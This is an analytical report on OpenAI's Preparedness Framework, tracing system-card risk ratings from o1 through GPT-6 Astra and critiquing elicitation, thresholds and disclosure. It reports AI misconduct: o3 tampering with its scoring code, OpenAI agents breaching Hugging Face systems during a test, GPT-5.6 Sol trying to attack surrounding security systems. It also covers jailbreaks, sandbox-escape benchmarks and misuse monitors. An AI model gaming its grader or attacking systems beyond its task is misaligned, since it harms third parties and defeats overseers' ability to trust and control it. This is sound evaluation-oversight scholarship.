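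The persuasion results raise similar doubts about how much the safeguards covered. OpenAI had trained o1 to refuse political persuasion tasks, and the mitigated version refused to write political posts, so OpenAI left it out of a comparison of them. In MakeMePay, a test that simulates fraud, the mitigated o1 received a payment in 27% of conversations and the unmitigated one in about 24%, though the mitigated version took slightly less money overall. For o1-preview in September, mitigations had cut the payment rate by more than half.

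### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

Some of the December results looked odd because o1 did worse than o1-preview. On MLE-bench, a new test that uses 75 past machine-learning competitions, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions when given ten attempts at each, while the mitigated o1 did so in 24%. o1 also solved fewer hacking tasks.

The analyst Dylan Patel asked publicly what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. He wrote that the Preparedness tests used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". He added, "I am not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better."

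Zvi Mowshowitz collected these exchanges in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He had drafted a review of the card, refusing to believe several of the results, before he realised that the tested model was not the released one. He thought OpenAI had failed both to test the right model and to explain what it had tested. He also asked about o1 pro, a version that uses more computing power on each answer and that the card did not mention.

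Mowshowitz thought o1 might really be Medium in more categories but would have been surprised if it were High, and he did not claim it was too dangerous to release. He worried that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a High model Medium. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released models, but had received no substantive answer when he published about two days later.

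When another user asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card, Roon said the company had to write more of these cards because progress was so rapid. He also said the Preparedness tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what the models could do.

This is a fair reason not to worry about a benchmark score that undersells the product, but a company certifying safety needs to know that the released model is no more dangerous than the one it tested. Roon was saying that the released model was more capable, so it could also have been more dangerous.

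#### OpenAI's clarification

On 19 December, two weeks after the release, OpenAI added a section called "Scope of testing" to the web version of the card. Together with the rest of the card, it shows which version each group of tests used:

| Tests | Version of o1 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias | The 5 December release |
| Preparedness tests, which determined the ratings | Near-final checkpoint |
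| External red-teaming | Near-final checkpoint |
| METR's tests of autonomy | "An earlier checkpoint" |

OpenAI explained that the released version was better at following instructions and formats, that the base model was unchanged, and that it had "determined" its earlier results still applied. It did not publish a comparison of the two versions on any Preparedness test. In a footnote, it said it had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the card did not cover.

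The clarification confirmed Mowshowitz's main point but also showed he had gone too far in places. He had assumed that the refusal and jailbreak results came from the wrong model too, but OpenAI had run those tests on the released one. He had also criticised o1 for scoring lower than o1-preview on StrongReject. The original card gives o1-preview 84% on that test, but the web version now gives it 66%, below o1's 72%.

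The change of version probably mattered more for some categories than for others. Better instruction-following is unlikely to add much to a model's knowledge of biology, so the CBRN results may well carry over. It matters more in long tasks with software tools, where one badly formatted command can ruin an attempt. The ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, the two categories OpenAI rated Low, rest largely on such tasks. OpenAI attributed most of o1's shortfall against o1-preview on the hacking tasks to o1-preview's "better instruction-following", and it then improved that ability in o1 before release.

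In September, OpenAI had at least published some new scores for the final o1-preview. The December card has no such updates.

### What a lower bound can show

OpenAI warns in the December card that its Preparedness results "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks". Better prompts, more fine-tuning, longer attempts or different scaffolding might bring out abilities the testers did not see. People who used a model for weeks might also be affected in ways a brief experiment would miss.

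Mowshowitz agreed, and pointed out that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound on its abilities. Let *T* be the ability at which a model reaches Medium in some category, *s* the ability the testers observed, and *c* what the model could do with the best possible elicitation. If the test is sound, *s* ≤ *c*.

- If *s* ≥ *T*, then *c* ≥ *T* as well, so the model has reached Medium.
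- If *s* < *T*, then *c* could be on either side of *T*, so the result alone does not show that the model is below Medium.
- To show that *c* < *T*, the testers also need a limit, *m*, on how much better elicitation could add. The model is below Medium if *s* + *m* < *T*.

If the released model is stronger than the tested one, the testers must also add an upper bound, *d*, on the difference, so the condition becomes *s* + *m* + *d* < *T*. OpenAI published no figure for *T*, *m* or *d*.

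A lower bound can therefore support the finding that o1 had reached Medium for CBRN and persuasion, but not, by itself, the Low ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy. Nor can it by itself support the finding that o1 was below High in every category, which was required for permission to release it.

Those ratings could still be right without the missing numbers. If a model fails almost everything a High model should be able to do, experts can reasonably judge that no likely improvement would close the gap. For example, o1 failed all of OpenAI's main autonomy tasks. But that judgment depends on the experts' estimate of *m*, and OpenAI did not publish one.

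METR's results suggest that *m* could be large. With scaffolding adapted to o1, the model performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model used the tools incorrectly. If an agent solved 20 out of 100 tasks and 70% of its 80 failures were spurious, fixing those problems could raise its score to as much as 76, although it might still fail some of the tasks for other reasons. METR had not received information about the tool formats OpenAI used in training, and did not consider its result a good upper bound.

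OpenAI responded to the uncertainty by releasing models gradually and monitoring how people used them. This can reveal mistakes, but only after the release, which was supposed to depend on the ratings. OpenAI rated its next reasoning model, o3-mini, Medium for autonomy in January 2025.

### The same model, measured twice

The cybersecurity results show how much a score can change even when the model doesn't. OpenAI tested the final o1-preview on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks for its *o1 system card* in September, and published new scores for it in December. The limits on attempts and tool use were the same both times.

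| Level of task | o1-preview, September | o1-preview, December | o1, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 43.0% | 50% | 46% |
| College | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| Professional | 7.3% | 16% | 13% |
| Rating | Low | Low | Low |

OpenAI wrote that the December results "differ slightly" from the earlier ones because of "updated evaluation methodology". The high-school score, which did not count towards the rating, changed only slightly. On the tasks that counted, o1-preview's professional score more than doubled, and the share of college-level tasks it solved rose from zero to a quarter.

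OpenAI did not say what it changed. If it improved the scaffolding or fixed faulty tasks, the September scores underestimated the model, and *m* is at least as large as the gain, which was 9 percentage points on the professional tasks and 25 on the college ones. If it replaced some tasks with easier ones, the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The college set was also much smaller than the professional one, so a few tasks could have changed its score substantially.

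The label was Low both times. That may have been right, because a model that fails 84% of professional tasks still has limited hacking ability. But OpenAI kept its threshold secret, so readers could not tell whether o1-preview had moved from far below it to just below it, or whether OpenAI had adjusted the threshold to suit the new method.

### The joint report by the US and UK institutes

The AI Safety Institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom also tested o1 before its release. They shared their findings with OpenAI beforehand and published them on 18 December. NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, summarized them in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. They did not use OpenAI's risk levels, and warned against treating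 the results as a verdict on whether o1 was safe to release.

The institutes' report therefore has no labels to compare with OpenAI's, but it is much easier to check:

| | OpenAI's card | The institutes' report |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | More than 100, unpublished | 40 public (US); 15 public and 32 private (UK) |
| Main hacking results | One score per level of difficulty | Success rate on every US task for five models |
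| Margins of error | None in the discussion of hacking results | Standard errors for the main US results |
| Tested version | "Near-final" | An early version with problems using tools, which the institutes described |
| Conclusion about risk | A level for each category | None |

The US institute used Cybench, a public set of challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. o1 solved 45% of them in ten attempts, with a standard error of 8 points, compared with 35% for the best other model. It solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography.

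The US institute also listed how long the fastest human team had needed for each challenge. The list shows that no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken people more than 75 minutes. That gives a much clearer idea of the models' limits than an average does, and anyone with access to o1 could run the same public challenges.

o1 beat o1-preview on Cybench by 45% to 35%, although it had done worse than o1-preview on OpenAI's college and professional tasks. The institutes had adapted their agents to help o1 recover from errors in using tools, which may explain the difference. The two sets of tasks also differed, and the institutes may have tested another checkpoint, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI's elicitation was poor.

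The UK institute graded its tasks from 0 to 6 by the skill a person would need, with the top two levels representing the skills of nation states. o1 solved 79% of the tasks for technical non-experts and 36% of those for apprentices, who have one to three years of professional experience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% and 46%. (The opening summary of the cybersecurity chapter gives o1 46% at apprentice level, but the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.) Only two tasks were at expert level and none were higher. The institute said it had too little time to assess the ceiling of o1's abilities.

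In biology, the US institute tested o1 on Cloning Scenarios, a test OpenAI had dropped. o1 matched the human experts when it had DNA software and its most common answer in 20 attempts was counted. This partly supports Righetti's objection that OpenAI had tested o1-preview under worse conditions than the experts, although the software alone made little difference to o1's score. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, o1 appeared to do worse than the experts. The institute remained uncertain what these results meant for real-world risk, and recommended studies of people doing hands-on laboratory work with a model's help.

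In nine AI development tasks, which involved improving a machine-learning system, o1 achieved on average 48% of the best human improvement, about the same as the best of the other models (49%). These results are relevant to OpenAI's autonomy rating, but the institutes did not test whether o1 could copy itself or acquire resources.

The UK institute withheld its biological findings from this report, and most of its hacking tasks were private, partly to keep them out of models' training data. OpenAI had the institutes' initial findings before it released o1, but in its card it says only that the tests took place and that the results are not included. It does not say there whether the Safety Advisory Group considered those findings when it set the ratings.

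## The last scorecards and their removal in April 2025

OpenAI published four more scorecards in the first two months of 2025 and then stopped. Model autonomy reached Medium for the first time in late January. In late February, OpenAI rated a model Medium in every category, including cybersecurity for the first time. Medium was the highest post-mitigation rating at which the beta framework allowed OpenAI to release a model. Seven weeks later, in April, the company replaced the framework and dropped the Low and Medium labels.

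| Model and date of card | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 23 January | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini, 31 January | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research, 25 February | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Operator is an agent that uses a web browser by looking at the screen. o3-mini is a small, fast reasoning model that is good at coding. Deep research uses an early version of o3 to search the web in many steps and write long answers with citations. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, built for conversation and general knowledge.

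On its web page for o3-mini, OpenAI showed the scorecard as a small panel with one label per category. The panel omitted the beta's separate columns for risk before and after mitigations, which would have been identical because the Safety Advisory Group had again set the two levels equal out of caution.

### o3-mini's Medium for autonomy

OpenAI had rated o1 Low for autonomy in December, but it rated o3-mini Medium. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) attributed the higher rating mainly to the model's results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real problems from open-source software. The results showed that o3-mini could "competently execute well-specified coding tasks".

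The score behind this was 61%, which came from a non-final checkpoint using OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging files. The version OpenAI planned to launch scored 39% with Agentless, a public scaffold. o1, which was rated Low, scored 48% with Agentless, so it beat the Medium-rated model in the only like-for-like comparison.

Using the best score was consistent with the beta framework, in which OpenAI had promised to look for the worst known case. The result casts more doubt on o1's Low rating. OpenAI said the non-final checkpoint differed only slightly from the launch candidate, so the tools probably account for most of the 22-point gap. OpenAI did not publish a score for o1 with the same tools. If the tools had raised o1's score by 13 points, o1 would have matched the result that led OpenAI to rate o3-mini Medium.

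Few of the other autonomy tests showed a clear advance. On its first attempt, o3-mini solved 92% of the coding problems from OpenAI's interviews, more than the o1 models did, but it only matched o1 on the multiple-choice questions. In the machine-learning competitions, it scored more than ten points lower than o1-preview. It also scored 0% on a test in which models had to reproduce changes OpenAI's staff had made to the company's code.

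OpenAI thought o3-mini scored zero because it followed instructions poorly, since it kept calling a tool that did not exist. Yet OpenAI also cited the model's weak performance on realistic research tasks as its reason for not rating it High. A zero caused largely by formatting errors does not support that decision well.

#### Had earlier models already met the definition?

Under the beta's definition, a model could reach Medium by completing well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial codebase with basic scaffolding. SWE-bench Verified is harder because its problems come from real projects. o1 solved nearly half of them, and the released o1-preview had solved 41%. On a literal reading, both models had probably met the definition.

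The definition sets no minimum success rate for coding, though OpenAI could argue that it required reliable performance and that solving fewer than half the problems was not enough. The ratings are consistent with a private threshold above 48% and no higher than 61% on SWE-bench Verified, but readers could not have inferred this from the framework.

OpenAI did publish a criterion for the other route to Medium, acquiring resources and acting independently. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that Operator was rated Low because it had not scored above 10% on all of the main tasks. Operator could register with a cloud provider and start a powerful rented computer in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed prompts. It failed the other two main tasks every time, mostly because it misread long strings of characters on the screen and made mistakes when editing code. Readers could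 use this rule to see how the results led to the rating, which they could rarely do with OpenAI's other ratings.

#### A change within the CBRN rating

o3-mini's CBRN rating was the same as o1's, but the nuclear and radiological reviews looked worse. Experts rated 54 of 123 conversations with the unmitigated o3-mini Medium, or 44%, compared with 10 of 42 for o1, or 24%. They initially rated another eight High, and later reviewers lowered all eight to Medium or Low. OpenAI did not discuss the increase. o3-mini did about 10% worse than o1 on a multiple-choice test of expert nuclear knowledge, so the reviewers may have been stricter this time or asked different questions.

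### Deep research: Medium in every category

OpenAI first released deep research on 2 February 2025, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) 23 days later, as it extended access to more users. Until then, customers were using the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity, and the public did not know its rating. OpenAI said it had completed its Preparedness tests and governance reviews before the first release and used the interval for further testing, so it could presumably have published the ratings sooner.

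The evidence for that rating was a large improvement on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, with 12 attempts at each:

| Model | High school | College | Professional | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research without browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research with browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |

The scores with browsing are too high, because the tasks were public and the model sometimes found published solutions. On the professional tasks, the single-attempt success rate with browsing fell from 29.6% to 17.7% after OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or answers. The remaining difference between the versions with and without browsing was within the margin of error. This analysis makes the rating more credible, since the version without browsing also passed OpenAI's indicator for Medium.

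Neither version reached the indicator for High, even with the contaminated attempts included. OpenAI still did not publish the thresholds for Medium or High. If it used the success rate on professional tasks, the threshold for Medium was above 21% and no higher than 47%, and the threshold for High was above 70%. OpenAI warned that CTF tasks are much simpler than real attacks, in which a hacker has to combine several weaknesses, avoid detection and work without knowing whether a flaw exists.

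#### Close to High in biology

Biological risk was rated Medium, as it had been for o1-preview in September, but the text beneath the rating was much more alarming. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That ability would raise the rating to High, and OpenAI expected its models to reach it in the near future.

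OpenAI did not name the tests it had in mind. Several results could support the warning:

- The unmitigated model without browsing scored above 20% on questions about every stage of making a biological weapon, including ideation, where o1-preview had been weak.
- With browsing, the unmitigated model scored 62% on questions about fixing virology experiments, 21 points above GPT-4o. The average human score was 40%.
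- On the tacit knowledge test, deep research scored 72% with browsing. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%.

Other results were less worrying. When the models had to find faults in laboratory procedures and write their own answers, the best deep research score was 28%, below the median expert's 42%. Biosecurity experts who tried 31 scenarios involving new weapons found deep research clearly better than o1 at generating ideas, but none of the scenarios reached High.

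A separate group of experts concluded that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by the model to create a biological threat. As with o1-preview, this does not settle whether the model qualified as High, because the beta framework required only meaningful help for that rating.

### GPT-4.5 and the persuasion rating

Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as its largest model but "not a frontier model", since it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most Preparedness tests. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional hacking tasks and 38% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI rated it Low for both cybersecurity and autonomy. Its SWE-bench score was one point below that of the o3-mini launch candidate, which OpenAI had rated Medium for autonomy.

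OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium for biological risk, higher than GPT-4o, the model it built on. OpenAI justified the rating in the same words it had used for other models, that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. GPT-4.5 matched deep research's 72% on tacit knowledge, but without mitigations it scored 59% on questions about magnification and 0% on formulation, one of the five stages. Two days earlier, OpenAI had also rated deep research Medium, though that model was close to High.

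The evidence for the persuasion ratings had shrunk. The o3-mini card had four persuasion tests, the deep research card had three, and the GPT-4.5 card had only two. Those two were MakeMePay, a simulated fraud, and MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. OpenAI labelled both "contextual", its term since September for tests that do not inform the ratings, so nothing in the GPT-4.5 card supported its Medium rating for persuasion.

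OpenAI wrote in both February cards that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. Real influence campaigns depend on repeated exposure and on how people personalise and distribute messages, and OpenAI's tests measured none of these. OpenAI also argued that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion. That is a sensible point about risk, but it concerns the product more than the model's ability to persuade.

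### What changed in Version 2

OpenAI published Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It kept High and Critical as capability thresholds and removed Low and Medium because, according to OpenAI, they had played no operational role. But in the o3-mini card, OpenAI had attributed "heightened monitoring" for CBRN and persuasion to their Medium ratings, and in the deep research card it had cited the model's four Medium ratings as a reason for stronger safeguards. The lower ratings had apparently influenced OpenAI's decisions, even though the framework did not require this.

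OpenAI also reorganised the categories. It would track a capability only if its risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that did not meet these criteria but still worried OpenAI went into a second group, Research Categories, which it would study without setting thresholds.

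| Category in the beta | Place in Version 2 |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Biological and chemical risks are a Tracked Category; nuclear and radiological risks are a Research Category |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement is a Tracked Category; long-range autonomy and self-replication are Research Categories |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria, without specifying which ones it failed. It cited its definition of severe harm, under which a risk must be able to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted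 that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion.

The definition of High in biology changed too. Under the beta, a model could be High if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat, even a fairly weak one. In Version 2, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. Helping an expert develop a new threat now counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. A model that enabled an expert to develop a less dangerous one would have been High under the beta but might not reach any threshold in Version 2.

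### Judging capabilities and safeguards separately

Under the beta, OpenAI was supposed to test a model and rate its risk both with and without mitigations. In Version 2, OpenAI called this approach "flawed". Zach Stein-Perlman explained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review for his newsletter AI Lab Watch, that the approach was flawed because refusals lower a model's test scores but users can get around them.

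The new process has two steps, each with its own report:

1. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. The Safety Advisory Group uses it to decide whether the model has reached a threshold, and can ask for deeper studies such as laboratory trials.
2. If the model has reached High, a Safeguards Report lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. The advisory group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing the plan. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

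Version 2 solves a problem with the old scorecard, which would have blocked the release of any High model whose rating stayed the same after mitigations. A High model now remains High after OpenAI adds safeguards, but the company may release it if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The public can therefore learn how capable a model is without guessing how much the safeguards affected its rating.

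Stein-Perlman thought this structure more sensible than the beta's but found the standard for safeguards extremely vague. OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that the safeguards would work. He argued that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right goal at any level of danger, so the phrase commits the company to very little. He noted that the biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

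Stein-Perlman's review also addressed a problem that had affected the o1 ratings, that test results give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. He wanted OpenAI to add a safety buffer to its results to allow for better elicitation, but Version 2 does not mention one. OpenAI also dropped the beta's promise to retest whenever effective compute more than doubled.

### What OpenAI promised to publish

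In its announcement, OpenAI described Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard'". So the table it had pledged to keep up to date became a report for its own advisory group. Version 2 does not commit OpenAI to publishing Capabilities Reports or Safeguards Reports, although The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI would release both with each new model.

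For "major deployments", OpenAI did commit to publishing:

- the scope of its testing;
- its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category;
- its reasons for deciding to release the model;
- any other information about the model's development or capabilities that was decisive;
- information about the safeguards, if the model is beyond a High threshold.

OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow for other reasons, and OpenAI did not promise to tell readers when it had left something out. It also did not define a major deployment or set a deadline, so it could again publish a card three weeks after a release. In the announcement, however, it said it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model release. For Research Categories, it promised only summaries "where feasible".

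Version 2 no longer requires OpenAI to maintain a scorecard with a level for every category. But it does commit OpenAI to publishing test results and explaining its decisions, which the beta never stated plainly. Stein-Perlman welcomed the commitment but expected OpenAI to keep sharing only what it already shared, which he considered inadequate on evaluations and elicitation.

Version 2 also dropped the beta's promise of independent audits. OpenAI did not mention this removal among the twelve changes it listed. Under the new version, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release needs deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman called the new wording "weaker but more honest" because, in his view, OpenAI had ignored the original promise.

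### The o3 and o4-mini card

The first system card under Version 2 came out a day later, on 16 April. In it, OpenAI (2025) reported the advisory group's finding that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any Tracked Category. The card contained no table of levels and no other rating for either model.

A reader who knew the earlier cards could still work out what the old labels would probably have been:

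| Area | Finding for o3 and o4-mini | Earlier use of the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Can help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat | OpenAI's stated reason for Medium since o1-preview |
| Cybersecurity | o3 solved 59% of professional CTF tasks without browsing | Deep research was Medium at 47% |
| AI research and coding | Can competently carry out well-specified coding tasks | OpenAI's stated reason for o3-mini's Medium |

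All three point to Medium for o3. OpenAI also repeated its warning that its models were on the cusp of High in biology. One result had moved closer to that threshold. A version of o3 with web access and no refusals beat the median expert's score of 42% at finding faults in laboratory procedures. In February, the best deep research score was 28%.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI added the more realistic test it had promised in the deep research card. o3 and o4-mini had to break into a simulated online shop and steal data from its cloud storage, without knowing where the weaknesses were. Neither succeeded unaided or with hints, but both often succeeded when OpenAI gave them part of the attack code. These results are better evidence than CTF scores alone that the models were below High, because the definition of High refers to complete operations against real targets.

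The new code scores were also more informative. o3 reproduced 44% of a set of changes to OpenAI's code, while o3-mini had reproduced none of them. OpenAI attributed o3-mini's score to trouble following instructions and using tools, so much of the increase may reflect better tool use rather than better research skills.

Because neither model reached High, OpenAI did not have to prepare a Safeguards Report. It still described a new monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology. In a simulation using 309 unsafe conversations collected by red-teamers, the monitor caught all but four, or 98.7%. OpenAI noted that the simulation did not include attackers who changed their approach after being blocked.

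### Clearer thresholds, fewer public signals

The best argument for dropping the lower labels is that they barely distinguished between OpenAI's strongest models by then. Deep research was rated Medium in all four categories, so any more capable model would have had the same scorecard until it reached High in one of them. Four Medium ratings would not have shown that o3 was better at hacking than deep research. Medium covered too wide a range, and a label for models close to High would have been more useful.

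The labels still separated strong models from weaker ones. GPT-4.5 was rated Low for cybersecurity and deep research was rated Medium, but under Version 2 both would be below High. Journalists and policymakers could also easily notice the first Medium in a category, whereas under the new system the equivalent warning about biology appeared only in the text of the card. Stein-Perlman did not object to the loss of Low and Medium. He complained mainly about vague standards and missing details of the tests.

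Readers lost more when OpenAI removed whole categories, because it stopped publishing the evidence as well as the labels. The o3 card has no persuasion, nuclear or radiological tests, although less than three months earlier reviewers had initially rated eight nuclear conversations with o3-mini as High. OpenAI also left out its own tests of whether a model could acquire resources and copy itself. Stein-Perlman agreed with removing persuasion but was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. He was more concerned that the publication terms do not cover long-range autonomy, which may determine when OpenAI needs safeguards against a model acting against its developers' wishes.

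The new framework's timing added to doubts about how much testing OpenAI was doing. The Decoder noted that it followed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Version 2 relies on automated tests for every release it covers, and on slower expert studies only when the advisory group asks for them.

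Outside testers reported some differences that the labels no longer showed. According to OpenAI's summary of their work, the security company Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. It concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, compared with about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, though it had updated its set of tasks between the two evaluations. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts, for example by tampering with the code that measured its score.

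## GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical rating

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026. By the summer of 2026 it was giving both ratings to whole families of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, covers the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found that none reached High in AI self-improvement. It said Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits, but fell short of Critical in cybersecurity because they could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened (well-protected) target unaided.

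By early August, GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in a real break-in. OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while attempting a hacking test. An unreleased model that OpenAI has not named also played a key role, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. The breach showed that a model without a Critical rating could do serious unauthorised damage during a test. It does not prove that Sol's rating was too low, because a second model was involved and the definition of Critical concerns hardened targets.

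### The August and September notices

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, but gives no scores.

OpenAI had never disclosed a rating this quickly. In 2024, outsiders waited 87 days after GPT-4o's launch for a rating in each category. This time they learned of a possible rating within a day, before OpenAI had released the model. Version 2 of the framework requires publication only for major deployments, so OpenAI went beyond its own rules and came closer than ever to the beta framework's frequently updated scorecard.

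OpenAI also said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which implies that some work had been running without them. The new measures included isolated testing environments, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of its chain of thought during training and testing.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra and published its system card. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) led with the restrictions, which would at first limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

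### The evidence for Critical

Under Version 2, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The beta's wording on zero-day exploits was stricter because it required a model to find them in all software, rather than in many critical systems.

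The most direct evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from two exercises on real products. OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In the kernel exercise, it broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

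These exercises fit the definition closely, because the flaws were unknown and the model worked alone. However, two products are not obviously "many", and OpenAI did not say how many would be enough. It withheld the products' names and settings to protect systems that might still be vulnerable. That is a good reason, but without those details outsiders cannot judge how well protected the targets were. OpenAI's accounts also differ slightly. In *Path to Astra*, it said the model combined several flaws to break the operating system, but in the card it said the finished exploit used one.

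The card also has results from standard tests, some of which the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI:

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break 22 pieces of software like those that help contain models | 10 solved | 1 solved |
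| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model had memorized old vulnerabilities. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data. On this version, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

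Irregular's findings partly conflict with OpenAI's. Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which adds some of the breadth that OpenAI's two exercises lacked. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published these results without explaining how they fit with the rating. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. Because the set-ups differed, Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't invalidate its successes in OpenAI's, and the rating can stand if OpenAI's two exercises were sound.

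Stronger outside support came three months later from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated corporate network with no deliberately planted route in and had its security design reviewed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes testing whether models could find and exploit a path through the network on their own, with their cyber safeguards switched off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, which matches the distinction OpenAI had drawn between the two models.

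### Safeguards and the case for release

OpenAI said it had to guard against attackers using Astra to build exploits or run whole attacks, and against Astra attacking something without being asked, as the agents in the Hugging Face breach had done. Because the second danger exists before release, OpenAI also needed safeguards during development.

OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the breach and held back certain larger training runs for longer. For the release, it trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added software that checks conversations for misuse and can block answers. Another monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model and can stop its work. OpenAI also reserved some abilities for people and organisations it had vetted, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

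Some of the evidence for these measures is easy to overrate. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison favours Astra because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, which the company then addressed.

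OpenAI also built tests from the hardest tasks in the exercise that led to the Hugging Face breach. The tests gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

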